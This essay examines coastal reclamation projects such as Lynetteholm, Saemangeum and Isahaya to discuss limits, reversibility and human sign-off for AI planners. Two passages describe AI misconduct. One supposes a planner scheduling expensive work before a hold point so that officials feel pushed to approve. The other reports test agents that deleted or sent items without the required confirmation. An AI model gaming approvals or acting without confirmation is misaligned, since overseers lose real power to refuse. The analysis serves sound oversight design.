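A better argument is that the Øresund link crosses the strait near the Drogden Sill, where currents are fast, while Lynetteholm stands in slower water beside a deeper channel that will still carry salt south. Christensen concludes that the peninsula won't change how often salty water enters the Baltic or how much does. But DHI's calculation already accounts for the location and still shows slightly less salt crossing the sill. Deltares saw almost no additional blocking in the simulation of the two modest inflows of 2018, but would ideally have liked it to include an extreme inflow, such as that of December 2014.

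DHI also compared the blocking with the effect of sea-level rise, which deepens the strait and lets more water through. It estimated that the rise would make up for the lost flow in about ten years. Deltares had strong reservations, because climate change will also alter winds, rainfall and rivers. The argument also uses the wrong baseline, because the sea will rise with or without the peninsula. Deltares wrote that Lynetteholm could be seen as cancelling about ten years of improvement in the strait.

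None of this shows that 0.24 percent would do noticeable harm. Sweden's meteorological institute, SMHI, accepted a blocking of 0.25 percent on its own, according to Christensen, but it was concerned that other projects would add to it. Transportministeriet, Denmark's transport ministry, confirmed that the assessment had left out projects not yet approved, as the rules allow. It listed several that might block the flow, including a ring road east of Copenhagen, a ferry port and two fixed links, and said that a study of their combined effect was under way. If those four each blocked as much as Lynetteholm, the five together would block 1.2 percent, though each developer could still say that its own share was within the uncertainty.

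Compensation dredging would have avoided much of the dispute, but it has its own side effects. Christensen objected that it works best where currents are fast, which is also where spilled sediment spreads furthest. *Notat kompensationsafgravninger*, a ministry note, warns that sediment could reach a popular beach and two protected areas. DHI studied the options in *Anlæg af Lynetteholm* (Christensen, 2022). After reviewing that study, Naturvårdsverket, the Swedish environmental protection agency, said it would still like to see compensation. The Danish government planned none because it judged the effect negligible. The objection about spill is reasonable, but the Øresund builders faced the same conflict and met both limits.

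### Lynetteholm in 2026

King Frederik tipped a load of stone onto Lynetteholm's perimeter in June 2026 to mark the closing of the ring (Vraa 2026, *Se billederne*). The ring is about seven kilometres long and contains about four million tonnes each of stone and sand. In late July, builders still had to finish about 200 metres of its northern side. By & Havn planned to start filling the second and larger phase on 14 August, according to the city's *Orienteringsnotat om Lynetteholms fase 2* (Københavns Kommune 2026). Filling should last until about 2050, and Vraa gives 2070 as the district's completion date.

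Resonans considers the project too far along to stop. Christianshavns Lokaludvalg's *Møde i By & Havns følgegruppe om Lynetteholm* (2026), a local committee's account of an April meeting, reports that the site had received only 3.2 million of 80 million tonnes of soil, or 4 percent. But the perimeter already closes off the channel, so leaving the inside unfilled would do little to restore the flow.

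DK Teknik & Miljø's *Ålegræsset nær Lynetteholm trives* reports that surveys found healthy eelgrass near Lynetteholm in 2022 and 2023. Leaf mass was slightly lower in 2023, probably because sampling took place earlier that year. These surveys can detect harm from construction close to the site, but not a slow change in the Baltic.

The project does have other numerical limits. By & Havn must compensate for the nitrogen and phosphorus that the work adds to the sea. Københavns Kommune's *Orienteringsnotat om delafrapportering 2025 for næringsstofkompensation ifm. etablering af Lynetteholm* (2026) predicts that the compensation will be sufficient, but says that the final tally can't be made before 2027. The conditions attached to the construction law also limit how fast the developer may pump displaced water into the Øresund. The first phase's pumping station had no speed control, and its monitoring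 data were hard to access. The city, which supervises the work, required proof that the developer had fixed both faults before the second phase could open.

Uncertainty can weaken even a simple numerical limit. The calculated noise at one corner of a marina was slightly above the limit for recreational areas. The city accepted this mainly because the limits for the marina's actual uses were met, but also because the excess was within the uncertainty of the calculation. If officials accept every excess that falls within the uncertainty, they effectively raise the limit.

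### What a limit needs, and which harms have no number

The Danish limits worked where engineers could quantify the harm and calculate how the project would change it. They knew how piers slow water and how dredging speeds it up, so they could adjust the design until the effect was close to zero. At Lynetteholm, the calculation was much the same, but nobody had decided in advance how much the project could block the flow, how to treat the uncertainty or whether to count other projects.

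An AI planner would need those decisions in writing before its search begins. For a strait, the government could set one total for all projects and subtract each approved project's blocking from it. It could also require a new project's estimated blocking, plus a margin for error, to stay within what remains. A developer with a poor model would then be allowed less blocking and could not use the model's uncertainty as an excuse. The total and the margin have to be realistic, because with an uncertainty of 0.25 and a total of 0.1 percent, even a perfect zero solution would fail a constraint that allows only a 5 percent chance of exceeding the total.

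Many of the harms in the reclamation cases would be harder to limit this way.

| Harm | What someone could measure | Could forecasters have calculated the project's effect? |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker tides at Saemangeum | Tidal range | Yes, from the size of the sluices |
| Pollution of Lake Shihwa | Oxygen demand, daily wastewater | Roughly, from population and water exchange |
| Loss of shorebirds at Saemangeum | Birds counted each spring | The loss of feeding ground, but not how many birds would settle elsewhere |
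| Decline of Hong Kong's dolphins | Sightings, births | No, and several causes overlap |
| Poor shellfish harvests in the Ariake Sea | Catches | No, the cause is still disputed |
| Lost livelihoods at Saemangeum | Active boats, income | Partly, but income leaves out much of what people lost |
| More shellfish digging in the Geum estuary | Diggers, shellfish taken | Only if someone had thought to ask where the fishers would go |

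The birds, dolphins and fishers can be counted, but a minimum number would be hard to enforce, because the dike may already be closed by the time a count falls below it, and the developer can blame something else. For these harms it is probably better to limit a cause that the builder controls, such as the area of tidal flat covered, the size of the openings or the speed of ferries. Such limits are cruder, and a planner may meet them while still doing damage, for instance by sparing the required area of flat in a place where few birds feed. But a limit on the area of flat lost at Saemangeum could have kept feeding grounds for the great knots without anyone predicting where displaced birds would go.

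## Reversibility: what can be undone, at what cost and how soon

A limit on how much tidal flat a project may cover matters most if nobody can restore the flat. If a government could recover the whole bay by opening the dike ten years later, it could set a looser limit and correct its mistakes afterwards. Developers often call works reversible, but the word has at least four meanings, and a dike can be reversible in one sense but not another.

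### Four meanings of "reversible"

In the strictest sense, reversibility means a return to the same state, with the same mud, water and animals. Relative reachability, which penalizes putting states of the world out of reach, uses this meaning. In a looser sense, only the function has to return, so that the bay again feeds birds or produces fish, perhaps with different species. People also call a project reversible if someone can still stop it or has enough money to repair the damage.

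Suppose a dike closes a bay, a clam that lived only there dies out, and engineers breach the dike twenty years later.

| Meaning | Is the dike reversible in this sense? |
|---|---|
| Same state | No, because the clam no longer exists |
| Same function | Partly. The mud can feed birds that eat worms, but people who sold the clam have nothing to sell |
| Option to stop | Only until the clam died out. Opening the dike after that could not save it |
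| Money for repair | Partly. A fund can pay for the breach and compensate the fishers, but it can't buy back the clam |

"Reversible" is too vague a description of this dike, because the developer could truthfully use the word and a biologist could truthfully reject it. A useful statement would give the cost of undoing the dike, the time it would take and what would stay lost. The law may also prevent a government from withdrawing a permit while it is still physically possible to stop the project. Money for repair can run short too. At Shihwa, cleaning up the lake cost more than building the dike.

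A species that survives elsewhere may still not return. Fisher and Hanemann (1986), in *Information and the Dynamics of Environmental Protection*, describe lakes where an inflow of nutrients feeds algae and the trout disappear. When the inflow stops, the lake doesn't simply reverse its decline, a pattern known as hysteresis. If a less desirable fish has taken the trout's place, the trout stay away even when the water is almost as clean as before. If the nutrients stop building up earlier, the trout eventually recover, though perhaps only after many years and not completely. When a breach is made may therefore matter as much as whether it can be made.

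### What waiting is worth

In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, showed that an irreversible choice should need a stronger justification when better information is coming. *Environment, Uncertainty, and Option Values* (Mäler, 2002) presents their argument as a decision over two periods. The example below illustrates it with invented numbers.

A closed dike would earn 20 points in the next ten years and 80 points after that, and nobody could ever remove it. The intact bay is worth either 160 points or 20, with equal probability, depending on whether its shorebirds can feed elsewhere. If nobody will find out which, the government compares the dike's 100 points with the bay's average of 90 and builds the dike.

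Now suppose that a survey will settle the question in ten years. A government that waits can keep the bay if it is worth 160, and otherwise build the dike and earn the later 80 points:

value of waiting = 0.5 × 160 + 0.5 × 80 = 120

Waiting is now better than building, although the dike is the same and the bay is still worth 90 on average. Economists call the additional 30 points quasi-option value. They come from being able to act on the survey, which a government can't do once it has built the dike. The dike would have to earn more than 120 points in total, instead of more than 90, to justify building at once.

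A planner will miss those 30 points if it replaces each uncertain value with its average, or if its list of designs contains "build" and "never build" but not "decide in ten years".

The result changes if engineers can breach the dike. Let *x* be everything the government loses by building first and then restoring a valuable bay: the price of the breach, whatever never comes back, and whatever the bay fails to provide while it recovers. Then:

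value of building first = 20 + 0.5 × (160 − *x*) + 0.5 × 80 = 140 − 0.5*x*

Building first is better than waiting only if *x* is below 40. If *x* is between 40 and 80, the government would breach the dike after a favourable survey, but waiting would have been better. If *x* is above 80, breaching would lose more than it gained, so the dike would stay for good even though engineers knew how to open it.

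Mäler shows that once restoration is possible at a price, the prospect of learning more is no longer always a reason for caution. Under some conditions, if the best first step is small enough, it is a reason to take a slightly larger one. The 1974 argument also depends on the information arriving whether or not anybody builds, but some facts about a bay emerge only from a trial, such as the long gate openings that officials never tried at Isahaya. This is a reason to run trials that people can end, which excludes closing an entire bay.

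### When doing nothing is irreversible

Critics of waiting point out that delay can also do permanent harm. Fisher and Hanemann analyse one such case, which they call a "sin of omission". A city that treats its sewage can stop if it later learns that the lake was never in danger, but if it waits and the lake passes a threshold, treatment comes too late, so the value of flexibility favours acting now.

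Their model has three periods, and the decision-maker learns a little more in each. It compares how useful later information would be after acting and after not acting. The information can be more useful after either choice, so an instruction to keep options open doesn't automatically mean building nothing.

The same is true on a coast. A storm surge can destroy a village while officials wait for a survey, and a salt marsh in front of a fixed sea wall can drown as the sea rises because the wall stops the marsh from moving inland. In the example, suppose that waiting ten years carries a probability *p* of a flood that the dike would have prevented, with a loss of 100 points. Waiting is then worth 120 − 100*p*, and the government should build at once if *p* is above 20 percent.

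The objection is sound, so assessors should test "do nothing" for irreversible harm just as they test the designs. But it is a weaker argument for building any particular dike. If a wall along the shore would protect the village and leave the bay open to the tide, the risk of flooding is a reason to build the wall instead. The developer also gains from a high estimate of *p*, as it does from a forecast that the fishery will decline anyway.

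### Criteria in use

Under American law, an environmental impact statement must list any "irreversible and irretrievable commitments" of resources that the project would involve. Agencies usually call a commitment irreversible if nobody can ever undo it, as with mined ore or an extinct species. They call it irretrievable if people lose the use of something for a time, such as the timber that would have grown where a road runs. Since Congress amended the law in 2023, the requirement has covered "Federal agency resources", which may not include every fishery or tidal flat. Neither the list nor the rest of the statement prevents an agency from approving the project.

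People who plan nuclear waste disposal have thought harder about degrees of reversibility. They usually plan to seal the waste deep underground in a repository that stays safe without anyone looking after it. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Reversibility of Decisions and Retrievability of Waste* (2011) summarizes the conclusions of specialists from 15 countries on whether later generations should be able to change that decision. It distinguishes reversing a decision from getting the waste back out. Retrieval is always possible in principle, even long after the containers have failed, but it becomes harder and more expensive at each stage as the repository fills and closes. The agency's retrievability scale charts these changes, along with how far safety depends on people still watching over the repository.

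The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency accepts that reversal will take effort, as long as the amount is reasonable. It recommends hold points at which officials consider whether to go back, using criteria agreed beforehand, and it wants them to tell the public that flexibility decreases over time. It also insists that a nuclear waste repository must be safe even if nobody ever retrieves the waste, so the ability to retrieve it does not justify going ahead with an unproven design. For a reclamation project, the equivalent rule would be that a promise to breach the dike later does not justify going ahead when the forecast is unacceptable now.

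Waste in a repository stays in its containers, or at least in one place, while officials deliberate. A bay closed by a dike starts to change within days, as happened to the shellfish at Saemangeum, so a reversibility scale for dikes would also need to record what has already died.

Malaysian reclamation assessments use a scoring matrix instead. The assessors give each effect five marks and combine them:

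score = importance × magnitude × (permanence + reversibility + accumulation)

Importance mostly reflects how far the effect reaches. Magnitude is negative when the effect is harmful. Each of the three scores in the brackets runs from 1 to 3, and for reversibility 2 means reversible and 3 means irreversible. The table shows two effects from the assessment of a 768-hectare project on the coast of Terengganu. The first is also recalculated under milder assumptions.

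| Effect | Calculation | Score | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burial of all seabed life under the new land | 1 × −2 × (3 + 3 + 2) | −16 | Minor |
| The same, if it were reversible | 1 × −2 × (3 + 2 + 2) | −14 | Minor |
| The same, if it were reversible and temporary | 1 × −2 × (2 + 2 + 2) | −12 | Minor |
| Foreign algae arriving in ships' ballast water | 3 × −1 × (2 + 2 + 3) | −21 | Moderate |

Irreversibility adds two points to the score for burying the seabed but doesn't change the label. The label may be fair, since the assessors found few fish and no rare species at the site, and similar seabed is common along that coast. But a unique flat would have received the same marks if the assessors had judged the magnitude to be the same, because an effect confined to the site gets an importance of 1. Even with the worst mark in every other column, such an effect can't score worse than −27.

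The mark for ballast water is odder, because the assessors rated the arrival of foreign algae as reversible even though they noted that the algae could establish themselves and alter the ecosystem. Changing that mark to irreversible would only move the score from −21 to −24.

A planner that minimized the total of these scores would give little weight to reversibility. It could permanently bury the flat and more than offset the two extra points by reducing how far a temporary plume of mud spreads.

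### How AI systems estimate reversibility

One approach is to have a system learn from experience what it can undo. Grinsztajn, Ferret and colleagues (2021), in *There Is No Turning Back*, define the reversibility of an action as the system's best chance of getting back to where it was within a set number of steps:

φ_K(*s*, *a*) = max P(return to *s* within *K* steps of taking action *a*)

The letter *s* stands for the state before the action, and "max" means the system acts in whatever way gives it the best chance. This is hard to calculate, so the researchers trained a neural network on an easier task. The network receives two moments from the system's past in random order and predicts which came first. If one kind of moment always follows the other, the change between them is probably irreversible, but if they occur in either order about equally often, the system can probably go back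 and forth.

In one test, an agent had to cross a garden where grass turned brown for good wherever it stepped. An ordinary agent walked over the grass, but one given an impact penalty for hard-to-reverse steps learned to keep to a stone path. Another version used a fixed limit that blocked every action with an estimated reversibility below 0.2. That agent spoiled no grass at any point in training, though it learned more slowly. The penalty also helped an agent solve all 1,000 levels of a box-pushing puzzle in which undoing a single push can take at least 17 moves.

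The method can rate an action that takes many steps to undo almost the same as a permanent one. Grinsztajn and colleagues prove that if a system tries every possible action with a probability of at least ρ, an action that it can undo in *K* steps will have an estimated reversibility of at least ρᴷ/2. With ρ = 0.1, this minimum is one in 2,000 for three steps and one in 20 billion for ten.

The method works even less well for bays, because it needs agents that vary their behaviour, and governments don't build and breach dikes at random. In the records of a country that has never breached a dike, open bays always come before closed ones, so the system would class dikes as irreversible even if breaching them would restore the bays. It could also make the opposite error if it learns from satellite images. A breached bay may look just like the original, and the system would then class the dike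 as reversible because the images don't show that the clams are missing.

Robotics researchers can check for such errors by comparing matched tasks. *REVERSAL-BENCH* (2026) pairs each irreversible task with a reversible one that has the same structure. In one pair, objects can fall off a table, and the reversible version adds a tray that catches them within the robot's reach. If a robot does worse only on the version without the tray, irreversibility is the cause. Coastal engineers can't run this check because they can't build a reversible copy of a bay.

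Much of the work from 2026 relies on people to declare what can be undone. *Revisable by Design* (2026) starts by distinguishing an AI agent's own information, which it can always discard, from its changes to the world, which it can undo only in part. A planner can freely delete a design for a dike, so reversibility starts to matter when its instructions reach a contractor.

*Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (Chen, 2026) proposes a form of insurance for agents. The scheme applies to an action if it changes something on an agreed list and the agent can't undo the change by itself within set limits of time and cost. The contract names a safe default for each action in advance, such as saving a draft instead of sending an email. The agent pays for the difference in risk between the action and its default out of a fixed budget. If the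 budget is too small, the agent has to stop, take the default or ask a person.

For a dike, the natural default is to leave the last gap open, though even this can do harm. The unfinished wall at Saemangeum had already weakened the tides. But the scheme does deal with a problem that comes from testing each step separately. A crane could perhaps have lifted out any one of the steel plates that closed Isahaya Bay, so a system checking them one at a time might have found nothing irreversible. Chen bases the charge on the running total, so splitting the work doesn't reduce it. If the charge rises with the square of the area closed, the charge for ten square kilometres is 100 points whether the builder closes them at once or in ten equal steps charged at 1, 3, 5 and so on up to 19. A developer could still reduce the charge by registering each step as a separate project, unless the contract counts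 them together.

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sorts the actions of software agents into five classes: no effect, restorable, compensable at a bounded cost, hard to recover and irreversible. An action is restorable only if someone has recorded the earlier state in full, the agent can restore it without help, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. A dike across a bay could not meet any of these conditions, because surveys never record everything in the bay, breaching the dike requires permits and contractors, and fish, birds and fishers respond to the closure long before anyone reverses it. The scheme classes changes to the physical world as "hard to recover" by default and requires an agent to ask before each one.

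Waghmare and Sufi also tested undoing an agent's edit to a file after another person had changed the same file. Restoring the saved copy erased the later change every time. A more careful method removed only the agent's edit when the two changes were in separate paragraphs, and left the file alone when they were on the same line. Reclaimed land has the same problem on a larger scale. Once farms or factories stand behind a dike, breaching it to restore the bay destroys them, which is why the farmers at Isahaya opposed opening the gates. Engineers can sometimes let the tide into part of a site and protect the rest, but only if the builders left that part empty.

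Assigning these classes is partly a matter of judgement. When Sufi reviewed the draft labels for 148 software tools with an AI system's help, the new labels matched the draft for only 75 tools, were stricter for 67 and were more lenient for six. Much of the difference came from assumptions about who could restore the original state and who might have seen the change. People rating construction works in a bay would presumably disagree at least as much.

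*POLAR* (2026) turns similar categories into a score. An action with an exact inverse keeps its full weight, one that people can only compensate for loses weight in proportion to what stays lost, and an irreversible one scores zero. If the full weight is 1 and breaching the dike would still leave 30 percent of the bay's value missing, the dike scores 0.7. This is a better summary than yes or no, but it leaves out the cost of the breach and how long recovery takes.

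Labelling actions by how reversible they are helps only if the agent acts on the labels. *Small agents should know what their tools do* describes training small language models in a simulated office where every tool had a declared effect, ranging from reading data to making an irreversible change. The paper classes sending an email as irreversible because the recipients will have read it. Before training, one model deleted or sent something 94 times without the required confirmation in one set of tests. After training, its success rate on familiar kinds of task rose from 53 to 99 percent. But agents that had never seen the declarations tied their caution to the names of particular tools and lost much of it with new ones, and adding the declarations to the tool descriptions helped only a little. A construction agent that has learned to ask before closing a sluice may therefore still approve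 the last load of rock without asking.

### What comes back after a breach

Coastal managers have breached many dikes on purpose, usually after building a new defence further inland. This practice, called managed realignment, is the best available test of whether closing off tidal land can be undone.

The tide and the vegetation usually return to restored coastal wetlands. *Hydro-geomorphological drivers across scales shape the trajectory of coastal wetland restoration* tracked 69 restored sites in Europe, North America and Oceania using four decades of satellite images. At more than 70 percent of them, salt marsh had spread or kept its full cover since restoration began. *Restoring blue carbon ecosystems* gives a range of 3 to more than 15 years for a restored marsh to become ecologically equivalent to a natural one.

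Some functions recover early. *Rapid carbon accumulation at a saltmarsh restored by managed realignment* (Mossman, Pontee and colleagues, 2022) found that a new marsh at a British site had stored more carbon than the construction work had emitted. *A Global Review of Salt Marsh Restoration* combined 492 measurements from 34 papers and found no significant difference in function between restored and natural marshes. However, only 59 of the measurements came from sites where people had simply let the tide back in, and a sample that small can hide real differences.

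The original mix of species is slower to return, if it returns at all. Plants and mud-dwelling animals often arrive soon after a breach, but natural communities are harder to recreate, according to *Using in situ management to conserve biodiversity under climate change*. Species counts can hide this difference because realigned marshes can have as many species as natural ones but not the same species, as *Ecological recovery trajectories of coastal wetlands following oil-well abandonment* notes. In that paper's study area, China's Yellow River Delta, the two oldest restored sites had more species than any of the six undisturbed comparison sites. The mix of species seems to be the part of recovery that goes worst, and researchers know least about it because only 13 percent of the measurements in the global review concerned which species were present.

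Evidence about the very long run is scarce. *Is saltmarsh restoration success constrained by matching natural environments or altered succession?* compared 22 British marshes, only four of which were on land accidentally reflooded by the sea more than 50 years earlier.

The habitat that recovers may also differ from the one the project destroyed. The great knots at Saemangeum fed on bare mud, so a satellite survey that measures success by the spread of marsh may be recording the loss of their feeding ground. Which habitat develops depends largely on the height of the land. Low sites stay bare for longer, which suits wading birds, while higher ones soon grow plants. Drained land tends to sink while the flats outside the dike keep receiving mud, so a site's height also depends on how long the dike stood.

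These results probably make dikes look more reversible than they are, because managers choose where to breach and often choose poor farmland that few people will miss. Nobody has a comparable record for land with a port or a town on it. Breaching a dike also does not restore a tidal flat buried under fill, and at Lake Shihwa, letting the sea back in did not revive the seabed at the inner end.

Recovery times vary enough to change whether a government should build. In the survey example, building first was better than waiting only if the total loss from building and then restoring, *x*, stayed below 40 points. Suppose the breach accounts for 15 points of that loss, the missing species for 10, and the fish and birds lost during a 15-year recovery for 20. The total is 45, so the government should wait. If the bay recovers in three years and the loss of fish and birds shrinks in proportion to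 4 points, the total is 29, so the government should build.

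## Human sign-off: who approves what, and when

Before contractors close a dike, somebody has to decide whether to trust estimates such as how long the bay would take to recover.

A sign-off has five parts: the proposed decision, a person with the authority to make it, the evidence that person sees, the time allowed, and a real power to refuse. If any part is missing, the signature may mean little. An official who receives a 900-page study on Friday and must answer by Monday doesn't have time to find a reason to refuse, even with the power to do so. A planner can also weaken a sign-off by presenting one design and leaving out the less drastic ones it rejected.

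### Hold points

Builders use hold points for work that will soon be out of sight. For example, a contractor may not pour concrete over the steel bars in a foundation until an inspector has checked them and released the work in writing. At a witness point, the contractor only has to invite the inspector, and can carry on if nobody comes.

If officials approve a project only once, at the start, they do so when the forecasts are least certain. With hold points, they can decide years later whether to close the last gap in a dike, using measurements taken around the unfinished structure. At Lake Shihwa, a hold point could have kept the dike open until the sewage works were ready.

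Hold points lose force as the builder spends money, even if everyone behaves sensibly. Suppose that the closed dike's net benefit of 100 in the bay example comes from land worth 150 and a construction cost of 50, and that a new survey puts the harm at 120. Before work starts, the project is worth 100 − 120 = −20, so the official should refuse. If the survey arrives after the builder has spent 40 of the 50, stopping saves only the last 10. Finishing is then worth 150 − 10 − 120 = 20, and the official should approve. Finishing pays whenever:

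harm still avoidable < value of the land − cost still to come

The most harm an official should accept therefore rises from 100 points to 140, although the bay is worth no less than before. Officials who don't want to admit to wasting money will accept even more harm.

If a planner's score depends on the project being finished, it has an incentive to schedule the expensive work before the hold point, because approval is more likely once the money has been spent. People should therefore fix the order of spending and approval before the planner draws up the schedule.

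### Do reviewers catch a machine's mistakes?

Automation bias is people's tendency to rely on a machine's advice instead of checking for themselves. In 1999 Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had 80 students watch gauges in a simple flight simulator. Half of them had a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to report a problem, the students using it responded 59 percent of the time, compared with 97 percent for students without an aid. When it recommended a wrong action, they took that action about 65 percent of the time, even though reliable gauges contradicted it.

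Students in a simulator have little at stake, but professionals make the same kind of mistake. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced rated about 80 percent correctly when the suggestion was right and 20 percent when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82 and 46 percent. An official reviewing a dike would have more time than a radiologist but less evidence to check against, since no gauge can measure how many shorebirds will come back.

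Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms, examined 41 policies that require people to oversee such algorithms. Green concluded in 2022 that people mostly can't provide the oversight these policies require, and that the promise of oversight makes faulty systems look acceptable while shifting blame to front-line staff. Green proposes that an agency first show that an algorithm suits the decision and that evidence supports the planned form of oversight. The public would then review the agency's case before the system is used. Much of the evidence behind this critique comes from frequent decisions, such as whether to release a defendant before trial. The critique probably applies less to a single closure prepared over months than to a steady stream of small requests.

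AI agents that write and run code often ask permission before acting, so they produce a stream of approval requests. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that users of its coding agent approved 93 percent of these requests. That rate doesn't prove the users were careless, because if only 5 percent of requests deserved a refusal, a perfectly attentive user would approve 95 percent. The approval rate doesn't show how many of the bad requests get through, which is what matters.

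Another Anthropic study, from February 2026, found that new users let the agent work without asking for approval in about 20 percent of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40 percent. But experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for new users. They seem to have switched from approving each step to watching for trouble. This works reasonably well for software, but it wouldn't work for an irreversible step such as closing a dike.

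Some measures do help reviewers:

| Measure | What researchers found |
|---|---|
| Ask for fewer approvals | Anthropic confined its agent to an area where it could do little damage, which cut permission requests by 84 percent in internal use |
| Make people think before they see the advice | In a 2021 experiment with 199 people, Zana Buçinca and colleagues found that this reduced reliance on wrong advice, but people liked the most effective designs least |
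| Hold people responsible for accuracy | Skitka and colleagues found fewer errors of both kinds |
| Train people about automation bias | Skitka and colleagues found fewer wrong actions, but just as many missed problems |
| Add a second person | Skitka and colleagues found that pairs did no better than individuals |

Extra signatures may catch fewer errors than expected. If two reviewers each missed half the errors independently, together they would miss only a quarter, but people who read the same file tend to miss the same things. Training reviewers also does not solve the more serious problem for reclamation, which is harm that the planner's file never mentions. A second reviewer would probably add more by working from a separate survey and writing down an expected loss before seeing the planner's figure.

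### Saemangeum: a condition that came too late

People made the forecasts at Saemangeum, but several parts of the sign-off were still missing. Koh, Ryu and Khim report in *The Saemangeum* (2010) that a feasibility study found the project would bring no economic benefit, and that the economic ministers recommended a much smaller one in November 1987. Within weeks, a presidential candidate promised the full project, and then won the election.

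Officials never settled what they were approving. Nearly a third of the money came from a fund that could pay only for farmland, yet at the opening ceremony in 1991 the president said the land would become an industrial district. The public had 30 days to comment that year, and no local resident questioned whether the project was feasible.

Opposition grew after the pollution of Lake Shihwa became a scandal in 1996. By then, two of the four sections of the project's dike were complete. In 1998 the national audit office called the project uneconomic, and the environment ministry said the water quality forecasts were not credible. The government stopped construction in May 1999 and appointed a committee of 30 experts to re-examine the project.

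The committee worked for 14 months without reaching agreement. The state company building the dike paid for the committee's survey. Members representing environmental groups complained that two thirds of the committee favoured development, that the economists on each side used different methods, and that the chair decided the final recommendation without consulting the others. This is the losing side's account, and Koh was a critic of the project. But whatever its membership, a committee is unlikely to agree on a result if its economists haven't agreed on a method.

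In May 2001 the prime minister let the Saemangeum project continue on conditions. The builders would complete the whole 33-kilometre dike and develop the southern part, near the Dongjin River, first. Officials would monitor the Mangyeong River and use the results to decide whether to develop the northern part. That decision was a hold point, but it came after the dike was closed, so the monitoring could have affected what the government did with the northern land but not whether the tide reached it. Four months later the government abandoned its policy of promoting rice-growing at Saemangeum, although it had just approved the land for farming.

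Construction moved faster than the lawsuits against it. The first lawsuit failed because the plaintiffs had no legal right to bring it. A group of 3,640 residents who did have that right sued in August 2001. While they waited, 157 members of parliament publicly opposed the project. The state company sped up its work and finished an 11.4-kilometre section in June 2003. A court suspended construction the next month, with only 2.7 kilometres left to build, and a higher court lifted the suspension in January 2004.

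In February 2005 the administrative court ruled partly for the residents, finding that the lake could not meet its water-quality targets. In December the high court found from the same facts that it could, and reversed the ruling. The supreme court upheld the reversal in March 2006, and the builders closed the dike in April. By then about 92 percent of its length had been standing for almost three years. The last gap in a dike is usually the hardest to close, but the builders had already spent most of the money for the wall, so a refusal would have saved much less than one in 1999.

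### Isahaya: a final order that nobody carried out

At Isahaya, the gates stayed shut even though the opponents won in court. In 2008 a district court ordered the government to open them for five years. The Fukuoka High Court upheld the order in December 2010 and allowed three years to prepare. Prime Minister Naoto Kan chose not to appeal, which made the order final.

But farmers had begun working the new land in 2008, and they feared salt water. They sued in another court, which in November 2013 forbade the government to open the gates. The government could not obey both orders, and courts attached daily fines to each. It kept the gates shut and paid the fishers, at first 490,000 yen a day and later 900,000, for a total of about 1.2 billion yen. In 2023 the Supreme Court let stand a ruling that the fishers could no longer enforce the 2010 order.

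The farmers were not parties to the fishers' case, so the judges who ordered the gates open did not have to resolve the conflict between the two groups. Delay had also created that conflict, because nobody was farming the land yet when an official committee recommended long trial openings in 2001. An approval that promises to reopen a dike if harm appears should therefore bar new users from the land until the trial is over, or require written notice to them that the sea may return.

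### Oversight in Europe, and a stricter test in Hong Kong

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires the makers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. Article 26 requires the organizations that use these systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. For some systems that identify people from their faces or bodies, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

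These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed that year to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for the uses the Act lists as high-risk, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The list covers safety components in water and electricity supply but not the planning of dikes or ports, so an AI system that plans land reclamation would probably fall outside it. Even for the systems it covers, the Act governs how people supervise them, not whether the projects they propose are worth the damage.

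Hong Kong's Protection of the Harbour Ordinance presumes against reclaiming land in Victoria Harbour. In 2004 the territory's highest court held that only an "overriding public need" could rebut the presumption. The need must be compelling and present, there must be no reasonable alternative, and the project must take no more of the harbour than necessary. The builder must prove all this with convincing evidence. For a planner, the requirement to rule out reasonable alternatives matters most, because the file would have to include the milder designs.

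Hong Kong amended the ordinance in 2025 to make decisions quicker and more certain. The Chief Executive in Council, in effect the territory's cabinet, now decides whether a large project meets the test. The Financial Secretary can exempt harbourfront improvements of up to 0.8 hectares and some temporary works. An exemption for a pier or a boardwalk seems sensible, but with large projects the government is often deciding on its own developments. People can still challenge those decisions in court. The ordinance never applied to the third runway, which lies outside Victoria Harbour.

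### The American law that protects permits from later changes

A new US law has made approvals harder to reopen. President Donald Trump signed the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act on 3 December 2026 (The White House, *Congressional Bill H.R. 2347 Signed into Law*, 2026). Two senators from each party had introduced it on 30 September (Congressional Research Service, *Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act (BAAJA) of 2026*, 2026). The Senate passed it 62 to 33 and the House 249 to 176 (Joule Post, *BAAJA Permitting Reform Becomes Law and Cuts NEPA Lawsuits to 150 Days*, 2026).

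The "project certainty" title of the amended Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act bill covers federal permits of any kind for projects whose sponsors are outside the federal government. Bookbinder (2026), in *The Managers’ Amendment to the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act*, quotes its central rule, which bars agencies from taking any new action that would revoke, suspend or "materially alter" a permit in effect on or after 6 November 2026. The ban applies to changes that would interfere with building the project or running it at normal capacity.

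Supporters want to stop presidents from blocking projects they dislike. *When "No Permit Needed" Becomes Permanent* (Jaramillo, 2026) gives two examples from the Trump administration, which withdrew the approval of the Lava Ridge wind farm and halted construction of offshore wind projects that already had all their permits. *Blowing in the Wind* (Farber, 2026) describes an attempt to withdraw the permit of a $5 billion offshore wind project that was already operating. IFP's *How to Create Real Permitting Certainty* explains that older laws offered little protection because Congress wrote them to prevent environmental harm and assumed that agencies would handle applications in good faith. A developer who fears a reversal will also demand a higher return or not build at all, even when the project would do some good.

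Critics object that the rule also protects bad permits. Earthjustice (2026) calls these "forever permits" and argues that they would bind a later government even if an earlier one had issued them illegally. An agency can still act to prevent harm to health or the environment, but only if the harm is "immediate, specific, urgent, substantial, and proximate", and its response must be narrow. Earthjustice says a raised risk of cancer would not qualify. The loss of the great knots at Saemangeum might not have qualified either, because it became clear only after two years of counts. NRDC (2026), another environmental group, supported the bill's power grid reforms but opposed the bill as written.

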